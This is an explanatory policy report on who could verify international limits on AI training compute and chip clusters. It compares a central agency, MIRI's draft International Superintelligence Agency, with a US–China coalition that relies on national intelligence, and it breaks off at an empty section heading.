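# Who Should Verify Limits on AI Development: A Central International Authority, a Coordinating Body, and National Intelligence Agencies

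## What would be verified, and who could verify it

Verification means finding out whether a party to an agreement is keeping it. It involves gathering evidence, which is called monitoring, and judging what that evidence shows. Arms-control treaties have relied on verification since the Cold War, and an international agreement to limit AI development would too. People who draft such agreements disagree about who should do the verifying. Some would create a central authority, an international body whose own staff inspect, analyse and reach findings. Others would create a coordinating body, which sets standards and pools information while member states do most of the monitoring and judging through their own agencies.

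Suppose an agreement caps the size of training runs, the long computations on thousands of specialised chips that produce an AI model, and one member suspects another of exceeding the cap. The first member's satellites have photographed a new hall beside a gas-fired power station, with far more cooling equipment than a warehouse needs. A shipment of chips left a factory months ago and never reached the data centre named on its export papers. Neither fact proves a breach, since many lawful data centres sit next to power stations and shipments sometimes get lost. Who investigates further, who decides whether this is a violation, and who responds?

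The usual definitions of verification assume that states judge compliance. *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford study by Harack, Trager and colleagues, defines it as any process by which member states can assess each other's compliance. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes tools that give one party more confidence that the other is following the rules. A central authority would take over some or all of the judging, so the term needs a slightly wider definition that doesn't specify who judges.

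### What each kind of limit leaves behind

A cap on training compute limits the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual steps of arithmetic. The Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust*, a September 2026 commentary from the Australian think tank, uses such a cap as its example of what an agreement might contain. Training compute is only a proxy for danger, as Scher and Thiergart acknowledge, but it can be stated as a number. A breach is hard to detect because it consists of what chips did over weeks or months, and a data center training a forbidden model can look much like one serving customers when seen from outside.

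Most of the evidence of compliance with a cap is therefore inside the data centre. Scher and Thiergart describe a scheme in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips have done, and a verifier re-runs a sample of the jobs on machines that both sides trust. The operator then argues that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. For example, a hypothetical site with 5,000 chips has 3.6 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If the verifier can account for nine-tenths of them, 360,000 are left over, which may be too few to matter. But the argument can fail when there are several sites, because ten like this one would have 3.6 million left over between them, as much as one site's entire capacity for the month. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over several places, so Scher and Thiergart think that verifiers may have to monitor even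 fairly small data centres.

A less intrusive check would be to measure a facility's electricity use. The Lowy Institute commentary cites early results suggesting that patterns of power use can help distinguish training from other computation. Scher and Thiergart expect this to be difficult against a well-resourced state that is trying to cheat, though they think temporary access to the code would help. These positions are compatible, since the Lowy commentary still calls for large-scale experiments in working facilities, and detection is harder when an operator schedules decoy work to disguise the pattern.

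A limit on unmonitored chip clusters makes the hardware itself the violation. If no state may keep more than a set number of advanced chips outside monitoring, verifiers need to establish only that the suspicious hall contains chips they haven't counted, not what those chips are computing. They can look for evidence in factory output, shipping records, buildings and grid connections. According to Scher and Thiergart, inspectors could begin with today's tools by visiting data centres, counting the chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none leave. New chips might also report their own location by exchanging signals with servers around the world. Because a reply cannot travel faster than light, a quick one shows that the chip is near the server. But anyone who extracts the secret key with which the chip signs its replies can make it appear to be somewhere else.

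Bans on certain kinds of research leave the least physical evidence. They are meant to keep the other limits from weakening over time. Better algorithms get more capability out of the same amount of compute, so a cap that is safe one year may be too generous a few years later. Harack and colleagues assume, as one of their deliberately pessimistic starting points, that this progress may be rapid, but they build their verification schemes around chips because physical hardware is easier to control than data or algorithms. A few people improving a training method may need only modest equipment and a shared folder. Verifiers would therefore have to rely largely on testimony, probably more than for either of the other limits. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews highly because they have strong precedent and can help check claims about development practices as well as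 hardware.

### Declared and undeclared sites

A declared site is a facility that a state has reported under the agreement, so inspectors don't have to find it. The difficulty is getting in and learning enough without taking away the host's secrets. Harack and colleagues call this the transparency-security tradeoff, because the openness that would demonstrate compliance may also make a state less secure. The tradeoff is severe in AI because a commercial laboratory, a weapons programme and an intelligence service may all use the same chips.

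Technical measures can ease the tradeoff. Harack and colleagues propose special-purpose verification hardware inside data centres and a jointly checked data centre where sensitive workloads can be examined without being revealed. They judge that states cannot yet verify rules about data-centre computation but could within a few years with serious effort. Scher and Thiergart note that more physical access can often make up for missing technology. This cruder approach is quicker but more demanding for the host.

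An undeclared site is one that the state has not reported, such as the hall beside the power station. Verifiers have to find it before they can ask for access, and its owner has good reason to say that the building is something else.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips from the factory onwards rather than relying on detecting secret data centres, partly because covert sites may be hard to spot and partly because the chip supply chain is narrow enough to monitor. If every chip's location is recorded, a hidden data centre would show up as chips missing from the records. This is a good idea, but it depends on an accurate initial count, which would come from self-reporting backed by inspection or from monitoring at the factories. A state that under-reports its existing stock at the start may have a hidden reserve that later tracking never detects. Smuggled chips could also escape the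 records, so tracking would narrow the search for secret data centres but not eliminate the need for it.

Searching can also require access. A photograph of a roof can show where to look, but someone then has to visit the site. Some treaties have provided for this with a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site, usually at another state's request.

### What intelligence agencies bring

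Much of the searching would rely on four kinds of intelligence. Imagery comes from satellites and aircraft and would have supplied the picture of the hall. Signals intelligence comes from intercepting communications, such as messages between the hall's managers and a ministry, and other electronic emissions. Human sources are people who share inside knowledge, such as recruited agents, defectors or engineers troubled by their work. Open sources include anything the public can lawfully obtain, such as planning applications, company accounts, job advertisements and commercial satellite pictures.

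In arms control, "national technical means" are a state's own remote monitoring methods, such as satellites and signals interception, when it uses them to check a treaty. The term does not include spies. It goes back to the American–Soviet talks that produced the SALT I agreements of 1972, in which each side promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. These methods could not provide everything the treaty-makers wanted to know, since a satellite could count missile launchers but could not see how many warheads were inside a missile.

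AI has a similar and probably worse problem. Harack and colleagues distinguish unilateral verification, which a state can do without the other's consent, from cooperative verification, in which the other state helps demonstrate its own compliance. They think unilateral methods can show the broad shape of a rival's activity, such as its investment in chips and power supply, but can't reliably reveal the details of its computations. If so, intelligence agencies are better suited to finding data centers than to establishing what runs in them.

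The four kinds also differ in who can own them. An international body can buy satellite images and read company accounts. It will rarely have its own interception stations or agents, and a state that has them may refuse to share what it learns because sharing can expose the source. So even a central authority with all the legal powers it needs may have to wait for a national agency to tell it where to look.

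### Five tasks

Verification and its consequences break down into five tasks, and an agreement can assign each one separately.

| Task | In the case of the suspicious hall | If central | If national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting evidence | Photographing the site, tracing the missing chips | The body's own sensors, records and analysts | States' satellites, intercepts and informants |
| Pooling it | Putting the photograph and the shipping record side by side | A common database that all members feed | Exchanges between chosen allies |
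| Inspecting sites | Entering the hall and counting chips | International inspectors | Teams from other member states |
| Judging compliance | Deciding whether this is a breach | A finding by the body | Each government's own conclusion |
| Enforcing | Making the state stop, or pay | Penalties that the body itself can impose | Sanctions, export bans or force by states |

"Central" and "coordinating" therefore describe how an agreement divides up the tasks, and a single body can be central in one task and not in another. The nuclear test-ban organisation, for example, centrally collects and pools data from a worldwide network of stations, 21 of them in Australia by the Lowy Institute's count, but its member states decide for themselves whether a tremor was a nuclear explosion. An AI body could just as easily have its own inspectors but no say over where they go.

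Enforcement capacity is the ability to stop or penalize a breach, for instance by cutting off chip supplies. It matters to verification because detection deters nobody if it has no consequences, and because evidence found after the forbidden model is finished may come too late to act on. States hold most of this capacity, whatever the treaty says about the other four tasks.

Trust has two meanings here. Trust between states is each party's confidence that the others are complying. Without it, each has a motive to assume the worst and cheat too, which is why, according to the Lowy commentary, an unverifiable cap would collapse. Harack and colleagues compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would be better off with restraint but neither dares to be the only one restrained. Trust in the verifying body is confidence in its competence and impartiality. The Lowy commentary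 argues that a verifier that hosts leading AI laboratories might go easy on its own companies or use an inspection to spy on a rival's methods. This concern applies particularly to national monitoring, since the United States and China have some of the most powerful intelligence services and are also home to leading laboratories.

Sovereignty here means a state's authority over who enters its territory, who sees its secrets and whose verdict binds it. International inspectors clearly reduce a state's control over the first two. Relying on national intelligence seems less intrusive because no foreign inspectors enter the country, but it burdens states unequally. States with satellites can watch those without them, which then have to accept conclusions they cannot check.

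### The political position in late 2026

No binding international limit on AI development exists, so proposals for verifying one are still only designs. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that on 23 November 2026, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on member states to develop a multilateral framework for managing AI risks within a year and place it under independent, credible oversight. The next day he asked the Security Council for "common methods to evaluate and verify risks", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). A framework could provide for evaluating how dangerous a model is without providing for checks on whether a state has kept its promises.

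US President Donald Trump brought together top executives in September, and they signed an agreement focused mainly on self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026). Self-regulation leaves an outside verifier with little to do, because the companies check themselves. Some prominent figures in the industry, including executives with ties to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX, want development to slow down, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want it to continue as fast as possible.

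Trump told foreign leaders on 19 November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). In an NBC interview the same day, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said that both leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that China prefers the UN as the main channel of AI governance, alongside direct talks with Washington, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

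The direct talks between the US and China have produced more than the global ones, though not a limit. Wu (2026) reported for the Associated Press, in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, that the two governments agreed in September to hold a regular AI dialogue and create a channel for handling AI-related incidents. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides expected to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release. Neither side committed to slowing development, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026). Of the five tasks, the incident channel performs a modest amount of pooling, with each side sharing what it chooses. Public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but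 Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The most recent step came out of Shenzhen. Bessent said on 20 November that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should begin without a human taking part (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This rule governs conduct and is unusually hard to verify. Harack and colleagues expect that, after five years of serious effort, states could verify rules on data-centre computation, but could verify rules on AI-enabled weapons only to a limited degree. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

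## The International Superintelligence Agency: a draft with one central authority

People who want a central authority for AI usually model it on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civil nuclear facilities. In spring 2023, OpenAI cofounders Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever proposed an equivalent for superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost any mental task (Klein and Patrick, 2024). UN Secretary-General António Guterres also backed the general idea that year. *Global AI Governance and the United Nations* reports that leaders have suggested a global agency more often than any other model, and warns the UN against creating a very broad one with no specific mandate.

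Early plans were rather vague about the agency. Miotti (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, drafted a ban on AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. States would report their own hardware and negotiate later about an agency to check them. Miotti drew on a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy and colleagues for an international consortium called MAGIC, which would oversee a moratorium above a compute limit. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wanted an agency to harmonise and monitor national regulation. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) raised two problems for any such body: its standards might not keep up with the technology, and states might see little reason to join.

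In September 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to kill everyone, published a detailed proposal for an International Superintelligence Agency (ISIA). The proposal is part of *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. MIRI calls the draft "a starting point, not an ending point" and says that its team are not policy experts.

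The design changed a little before publication. Scher's talk that August, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), described a treaty of 16 articles and a body called the IAIA. The published treaty has 15 articles and sets the limit on unmonitored chips twice as high. It seems to have stayed much the same since then. In June 2026, MIRI's *Article IX* on the book's website still included the ISIA. By then, however, MIRI had published a different design, described in its *Summary* (2026), in which the United States and China act by consensus and each verifies through its own intelligence.

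### What the agency would control

The ISIA treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in 2025, took about three times that much. The cap on further training of existing models would be lower, at 10²³ FLOP. States would report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP in advance, and the agency could refuse or pause them. Smaller runs would need no approval.

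Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would also have to be in a facility that the state has declared to the agency. MIRI calculates that 16 H100s could complete a run of 10²² FLOP in about a week but would need two years to reach 10²⁴. Anyone cheating would therefore have to link several small clusters or hide a larger one.

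### Three organs

All member states would sit in the Conference of the Parties, which would meet at least once a year and give each state one vote. It would set overall policy, adopt the budget and elect part of the Executive Council. Members would have to contribute money on a scale based on the UN's, with a minimum and a maximum, and could give extra for safety research.

The Executive Council would have 15 seats. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) would always hold five. The conference would fill the other ten for two-year terms, electing half each year and spreading the seats geographically. The Executive Council would approve challenge inspections and decide whether a state had broken the treaty.

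The Technical Secretariat would be the agency's staff, with divisions that track chips, check how data centres use them, control research and pool information. The council could appoint or recall the Director-General by a two-thirds vote. The Director-General's term would be four years, renewable once.

The Director-General could immediately change the training thresholds, the permitted size of an unmonitored cluster or the boundaries of forbidden research if waiting would create a security risk. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Council members would first try for consensus, but after 24 hours a majority of those present and voting could decide. MIRI's *Article III* thus addresses the worry that standards will fall behind. If someone published a training method that needed half the usual compute, the Director-General could halve the threshold that day.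 But one official could also make a lawful project unlawful overnight, and its owner might lose a month of work even if the council later disagreed. MIRI accepts that world leaders may hesitate to delegate so much, though it thinks technical experts have equally good reason to distrust politicians with technical definitions.

### Ordering an inspection

Suppose again that a member suspects the new hall beside the gas-fired power station. The member could ask the agency for a challenge inspection. The agency's own analysts could also bring the case to the council, so an engineer's tip might lead to an inspection without any government openly making an accusation.

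The council would then vote, with one vote per member. Ten members, two-thirds of the council, make a quorum. The treaty text contains no veto, and no rule stops an accused state from voting on its own case. Approval takes "a majority", which could mean several things:

| Meaning of "majority" | All 15 attend and vote | Ten attend and vote | Ten attend, five abstain |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than half of all members | 8 votes | 8 votes | 8 votes, so it fails |
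| More than half of those attending | 8 votes | 6 votes | 6 votes, so it fails |
| More than half of votes for and against | 8 votes | 6 votes | 3 votes |

Approval probably takes eight votes. MIRI's *Article X* requires "a majority of the Executive Council", which most naturally means a majority of all 15 members. The looser phrase "present and voting" appears only in the rules for the Director-General's emergency changes. But a treaty that lets inspectors into secret buildings should state the threshold explicitly, because the accused state's lawyers will look for the reading that suits them.

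On any of these readings, the five permanent members could not block an inspection alone. If all five voted against it, the ten elected members could still provide eight votes. If all five stayed away, those ten would be exactly a quorum, but a sixth absence would prevent the vote. Under the eight-vote reading, this creates an odd loophole, because six members could block a request by staying away, while defeating it in a vote would take eight members voting no or abstaining.

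Once the agency called the inspection, the host state would have 24 hours to open the site. During that time officials could watch the building and search people and vehicles leaving it. This should stop anyone from removing large numbers of chips, but it would do less to stop them from deleting records of what the chips had been used for. Article X also sets no deadline for the council's vote, so a slow debate could give the host much longer than a day.

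Both the accused state and the state that requested the visit would have to approve the inspectors. The accused state could block an inspection by rejecting every name, so MIRI has the agency keep lists of inspectors approved in advance. The agency could inspect any one country at most 20 times a year unless the council changed the limit. That's about one visit every 18 days, which seems like plenty for a small country but perhaps not for one with hundreds of large data centres.

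If the inspectors found forbidden training, the council could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend "Protective Actions". States would carry out these actions, which range from sabotage by cyberattack to airstrikes on AI hardware. A state with credible evidence could act before the council ruled, and the council would review the action afterwards. The ISIA would therefore have central authority to inspect and judge but depend on its members for enforcement.

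### What the agency collects and what it receives

The agency would collect most of the evidence at declared sites itself. Its staff could stay in the data centre, install tamper-proof cameras, measure power, heat and network traffic, and re-run declared jobs on the agency's own machines. They would also track new chips from factory to installation, and states would have to give two weeks' notice before moving any. If the agency could not tell what a set of chips was doing, the operator would have to switch them off. To check the research ban, the agency could interview researchers and place auditors inside high-risk organisations.

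The agency would learn much less by itself about undeclared sites. Its chip records might show that hardware was missing, and whistleblowers could report directly to it. Members would have to forbid retaliation against whistleblowers and offer them asylum. The agency would depend on governments for most other leads, and Article X calls their information gathering "a key source". Each state would promise to use its national technical means, and not to interfere with other states' means or hide things from them.

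Yet Article X does not require states to hand over what they find. MIRI argues in its commentary that giving an international body an intelligence service good enough to reassure governments would be unprecedented, and also unnecessary because governments that fear superintelligence will watch each other anyway. That fear is a good reason to expect governments to spy, but a weaker reason to expect them to share what they learn. A government might keep quiet about a rival's hidden data centre to protect its sources or to use the secret in private negotiations.

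### The case for one authority

MIRI centralises verification mainly so that one body can keep the limits up to date, check compliance and receive confidential intelligence from everyone. It also expects states to trust each other more after working together in the agency for some time.

A central authority would help states that have no satellites and would otherwise depend on what stronger countries tell them. Under the ISIA, they could request inspections and win seats on the council. If the agency found that a declared training run broke the treaty, it would have to give every member enough information to judge for itself. The advantage is smaller for hidden sites, because a request needs credible information, and a country with little or no intelligence service would often have none.

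Findings from a mixed international team should also be harder to dismiss as partisan. If the United States alone accused China of hiding a data centre, China could call the accusation a pretext, and many governments would suspect that it was. China could not as easily say that about inspectors it had approved. However, 15 governments would make the final judgement, and a vote of eight to seven would look political whatever the inspectors had seen.

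The remaining advantage is a single standard, since the same staff would count chips and FLOP the same way in every country. The one large exception is that the agency could use less intrusive methods at sensitive data centres, such as those of armies and intelligence services. MIRI's *Article VII* defends this as a way to make the treaty acceptable but concedes that states may see it as unfair. That objection would be reasonable, because the countries with the largest secret computing facilities would benefit most, and a military data centre is an obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

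### The practical objections

The ISIA would have to recruit staff while its first deadlines were running. States would have 120 days after the treaty took effect to move their clusters into declared facilities, and ISIA staff would be supposed to oversee the process. The IAEA, by contrast, was founded in 1957 and was more than a decade old when it took on new work under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1970. The ISIA would also need people who understand advanced AI. MIRI estimates that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, which is not a large pool for a worldwide inspectorate, and some of them would presumably not want to police their former colleagues.

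Member governments could lend experts at first and phase in the declarations. One variant that MIRI discusses starts with data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first ten days and moves to those above 10,000 over the next 30 days. This would suit a small staff but give owners of smaller clusters more time to hide them.

Leaks are a more serious objection, because the agency would hold much that others want to steal. For a reported training run, it would receive the code, supervised access to the data and, on request, a copy of the finished model. It would also know the names of whistleblowers and some of what rival intelligence services had discovered about each other. MIRI's safeguards include logs of who has looked at the data, protections against copying, and a rule that inspectors pass on only what matters to the treaty. MIRI also cites the IAEA, whose staff face criminal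 penalties for leaking.

The draft also suggests borrowing a safeguard from intelligence alliances, where the service that supplied a secret decides who else may see it. This would reassure the supplier, but council members might have to vote on sending inspectors into a country based on evidence that most of them had never seen, and the accused state would point this out.

### Kozyulin's doubts about an atomic agency for AI

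Vadim Kozyulin, chief researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI equivalent of the IAEA is unlikely. In Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (5 October 2026), he says that calls for a comprehensive ban are politically understandable but that verifying one is practically impossible. He argues that advanced projects may be secret and that AI has a great many users, spreads quickly, often has both civilian and military uses, and can be built into all kinds of systems. He adds that the Pentagon's position matters because American military officials know how hard AI is to control.

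The usual reply to the point about secrecy is that the hardware is difficult to hide. MIRI thinks intelligence services could probably find data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents, though finding those below 100 may be quite difficult. New chips are easier to track because few companies make them. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC has about 90 percent of the market for the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Scher guesses that about three factories in the world make the main component of AI chips.

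The number of users would matter little if the agency only had to stop large training runs, because people can use a model without training a new one, and the treaty would let them continue. But MIRI acknowledges that checking what existing models do is much harder than detecting the training of new ones. Its design relied on a judgement from August 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence much. That judgement is out of date because AI now does a growing share of the research at leading laboratories, so Kozyulin's objection is stronger now than when MIRI published the draft. MIRI warned that verification might become impossible if capabilities advanced for too long before a treaty.

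Dual use is a less convincing objection on its own. Nuclear material also has civilian and military uses, and IAEA inspectors work in civilian plants for that reason. Kozyulin's objection about secret research is stronger, since such research leaves little physical evidence. Scher calls the verification of research bans one of the plan's weak points. An ISIA could therefore probably verify the limits on large clusters much better than it could verify the full ban that Kozyulin has in mind.

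### Whether great powers would rely on it

The Pentagon's attitude is a political obstacle that better sensors won't remove. MIRI accepts that governments may be unable to give an international organisation this much authority within their own countries, or may suspect that its most powerful members control it. The permanent members of the Security Council would have to accept inspections they could not veto. A state that wanted to leave would also have to give a year's notice and, before it left, remove or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment under the agency's supervision.

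Taiwan is a particular difficulty because the agency would need to monitor its chip factories while China held a permanent council seat. MIRI proposes copying an existing arrangement under which the IAEA inspects Taiwanese nuclear facilities through an agreement with Taiwan and the United States. This precedent helps with the legal problem, but chips matter far more to Taiwan's economy and security than reactors do, so its government might ask for a lot in return.

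*International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear historical case of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The paper suggests reconsidering an international monopoly over advanced AI, which would need less intrusive monitoring but might require states to give up some sovereignty.

Scher thinks superintelligence differs from earlier weapons because it could destroy the state that built it. Unlike a nuclear arsenal, a superintelligence that nobody can control gives its owner no advantage. If leaders believed this, they might give up a great deal of secrecy to make sure nobody cheated. But they could want strict inspections and still not trust an international agency to carry them out, and the fear of missing one violation might make them rely even more on their own intelligence services.

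The treaty gives weaker states a strong reason to join, because only members could own large clusters of AI chips and sales to outsiders would normally be refused. That pressure is weaker on the countries that control the chip supply. For governments that would not accept the whole treaty, MIRI suggests that a central body could set and update the limits while states arranged verification and enforcement themselves. Another option is to begin with only the United States and China, which would give up less autonomy in a narrow agreement with each other than in a worldwide one.

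## The United States–China coalition: a draft that relies on national monitoring

In November 2025, MIRI's researchers expanded their fallback options for governments that would not accept the ISIA into a full draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China, which would check each other mainly through their own intelligence services. A small international staff, the Coalition Technical Body (CTB), would coordinate the work. Much of the text comes from the ISIA treaty and the rules are nearly the same, but different people would check compliance.

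### Nearly the same limits

The draft's main thresholds match the ISIA's. It bans training above 10²⁴ FLOP, requires approval and monitoring for training above 10²² FLOP, and bans undeclared clusters more powerful than 16 H100s. Scher and colleagues add a matching limit of 1,280 gigabytes on the cluster's memory, to make it harder to spread a forbidden run across many small clusters.

Developers had already trained models above the cap when the draft came out. Training took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10²⁴ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had used more than 10²⁴. Many of these are available to download and nobody can withdraw them, so the coalition would instead stop people from improving them with large amounts of further training.

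The cap is low partly because training methods keep improving. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP could achieve what used to take 2.7 × 10²⁵. GPT-4 was the first model to pass 10²⁵, according to MIRI's plain-language summary. To slow this progress, the draft restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer or make violations harder to detect. The ISIA's restrictions were broader and covered almost any gain in efficiency. A narrower rule does less damage to science but is harder to apply, because verifiers have to judge how much a project advances superintelligence, not just whether it makes AI better.

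The draft also keeps the ISIA's 120-day deadline for declaring clusters, which looks unrealistic. The drafters' own timetable allows 100 days to register clusters above 100 H100-equivalents and runs into the second year for smaller ones. Many governments would therefore miss the deadline without trying to cheat, and a suspicious rival might think they were cheating.

### Two members and two vetoes

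This draft drops the ISIA's assembly of all members and its 15-seat council. An Executive Council consisting of the United States and China would set policy, pay for the CTB, appoint its Director-General and approve challenge inspections. The two countries would make new decisions by consensus, and either could veto a decision by the CTB. Other countries might join the council later, though MIRI describes it as "initially and perhaps ultimately" just these two. Each new member would also have a veto, so making the council more representative would make it harder to reach decisions.

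Requiring consensus makes it harder for one government to loosen the limits quickly, which Scher and colleagues count as an advantage, but it also makes the limits harder to tighten. The Director-General could still make emergency changes, but after 30 days they would need the approval of both powers instead of a majority. If either government objected to a lower cap, the cap would return to its old level, even if a more efficient training method had made the change necessary. The draft is unclear about whether a veto could end an emergency change before the 30 days were up.

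### Article X, step by step

Under Article X, national agencies would gather most of the evidence about hidden activity. Each member would monitor the others with its own capabilities, including its intelligence services, and the CTB would set common standards. As under the ISIA, members would promise not to obstruct each other's national technical means or hide things from those means.

These promises make sense for satellites, since a state should not blind one or camouflage a chip delivery. But the draft's definition of national technical means also includes "cyber" capabilities, where the promises are harder to apply. If American intelligence has broken into a Chinese data centre's network, it is unclear whether engineers who fix the weakness are interfering with verification or just doing their jobs. The draft protects only monitoring that respects international law, which doesn't settle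 much because governments disagree about how the law applies to spying. The ISIA treaty has the same definition, but the coalition would depend more on such methods.

The CTB would pool the information it received, including declarations, chip registers, inspection results and tips, and pass everything to Washington and Beijing. It would not "filter or withhold information" from either. This differs sharply from the ISIA treaty, published as *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* on the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, under which the agency would keep the details of a declared training run to itself unless it found a violation. Because both powers would receive everything, neither would have to worry that the staff were favouring the other.

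But it also gives both of them a reason not to tell the CTB anything secret. If the CIA reported a hidden Chinese data centre, the CTB would have to give the report to China, which could move the chips and start looking for the CIA's source. Scher and colleagues want the CTB to be secure enough that intelligence services will accept the risk to their methods, but security cannot help if the CTB must share the secret with the state it concerns. Pooling would probably work well for declared sites and for hidden sites in third countries, but it would work badly for hidden sites in the United States and China, which matter most.

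Whistleblowers face a similar problem. The draft would keep the ISIA's protections for them, including asylum, and the CTB would reveal a name only when strictly necessary. But if an engineer reported a secret project in Shanghai, this confidentiality may conflict with the duty to pass everything to Beijing. The engineer could report anonymously, but a detailed description of the project may leave only a few dozen suspects. Telling the Americans directly might be safer, and the draft would also protect engineers who did that.

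If the evidence pointed to a particular building, any member could request a challenge inspection, but both council members would have to agree to it. The procedure would then be almost the same as the ISIA's, including access within 24 hours and a limit of 20 inspections a year in any one country. The host and the requesting state would still both have to accept the inspectors, but the inspectors would not have to be staff of an international agency.

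Finally, the United States and China would each assess compliance independently, using the CTB's information and their own. They wouldn't have to reach the same conclusion.

### What stays central

The CTB would keep the jobs that require a single shared decision, such as maintaining the list of approved training techniques. Runs above 10²² FLOP could use only techniques on that list. If Washington and Beijing kept separate lists, a run could comply with one and violate the other. The list would also help inspectors, because an unfamiliar technique in a developer's code would suggest that someone had done forbidden research.

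CTB staff could test models trained within the limits, to check whether the limits were still low enough. Like the ISIA's staff, they could also pause a run that showed worrying abilities. The CTB would be stricter than the ISIA about transfers of AI chips, since it would have to approve every one, while the ISIA only had to be given the chance to watch.

Starting a monitored run, however, would require written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. A French company that wanted to train a translation model with 10²³ FLOP, for example, would need approval from two foreign governments unless the CTB had made an exception for that kind of work. Under the ISIA treaty, by contrast, 30 days without a response from the agency would count as approval unless it had asked for more time.

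### Why so little is central

Scher and colleagues believe that the United States and China would each insist on reaching their own conclusions, so their draft gives both governments information instead of asking them to defer to an agency. This preserves as much of the two countries' autonomy as possible and doesn't interfere with their existing intelligence work. It also resembles American and Russian nuclear treaties, in which the parties verified compliance themselves.

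They also repeat MIRI's earlier argument that giving an international body an intelligence service good enough to reassure great powers would be "unprecedented" and unnecessary. That is a good argument against giving such a body spies and satellites, but it does not explain why the coalition should give up central inspectors or majority votes. MIRI had already made the same argument about the ISIA, which would still have had its own inspectors. The case for giving up central inspectors and majority votes therefore rests on what Washington and Beijing would accept.

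MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) compares the plan with wartime alliances between rivals, such as the one in which the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended their civil war to fight Japan. Partners in such an alliance cooperate against a threat without merging their armies or trusting each other very far. MIRI concedes that coalitions last only as long as the threat does. Another difficulty is that both Chinese factions could see the Japanese army, whereas in the scenario MIRI finds plausible, one power is fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone and the other only has enough doubt to hesitate. The less worried partner would be more tempted to cheat, and the other would know this.

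The drafters don't expect governments to adopt the whole agreement at once. They describe six stages, beginning with joint declarations and limited exchanges of information. The full agreement comes in the fourth stage. The incident channel that the two governments agreed to create in September 2026 resembles the secure communication lines in the second.

| | ISIA | Coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Council | 15 states, voting by majority | United States and China, by consensus |
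| Monitoring declared sites | Agency staff | States, with the CTB coordinating |
| Approving runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The agency | American and Chinese inspectors, both in writing |
| Details of declared runs | Stay with the agency unless it finds a violation | Go to Washington and Beijing |
| Ordering a challenge inspection | A majority of the council | Both powers |
| Paying for the body | All members | Council members |
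| Using force | States | States |

### A suspicious site in a third country

If the hall beside the gas-fired power station were undeclared and contained 10,000 H100-equivalents, worth roughly $310 million at 2025 prices, those chips could finish a forbidden run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 1.2 days. Both drafts include a complaints procedure that gives the accused state five days to explain itself. That is enough time for about four such runs, so a worried member would do better to ask for an inspection immediately.

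If the hall is in a third member state, the ISIA's council would probably need eight votes to send inspectors. Under the coalition draft, only the United States and China would have to agree, and they might do so within hours if neither had a reason to protect the host. Both councils could demand that the host give up its hardware or call for sanctions, but the coalition's demand would carry more weight because it would come from the two countries whose markets and chips the host most needs.

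This works less well if the United States or China has a reason to protect the host. An American company might own the hall, or the host government might be a close partner of China. A single veto could then keep the inspectors out, whereas no single state could block an inspection in the ISIA. The neighbour that first noticed the hall could request an inspection under either draft, but under the coalition it would have no vote and no other council members to lobby.

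### The same site in Nevada or Inner Mongolia

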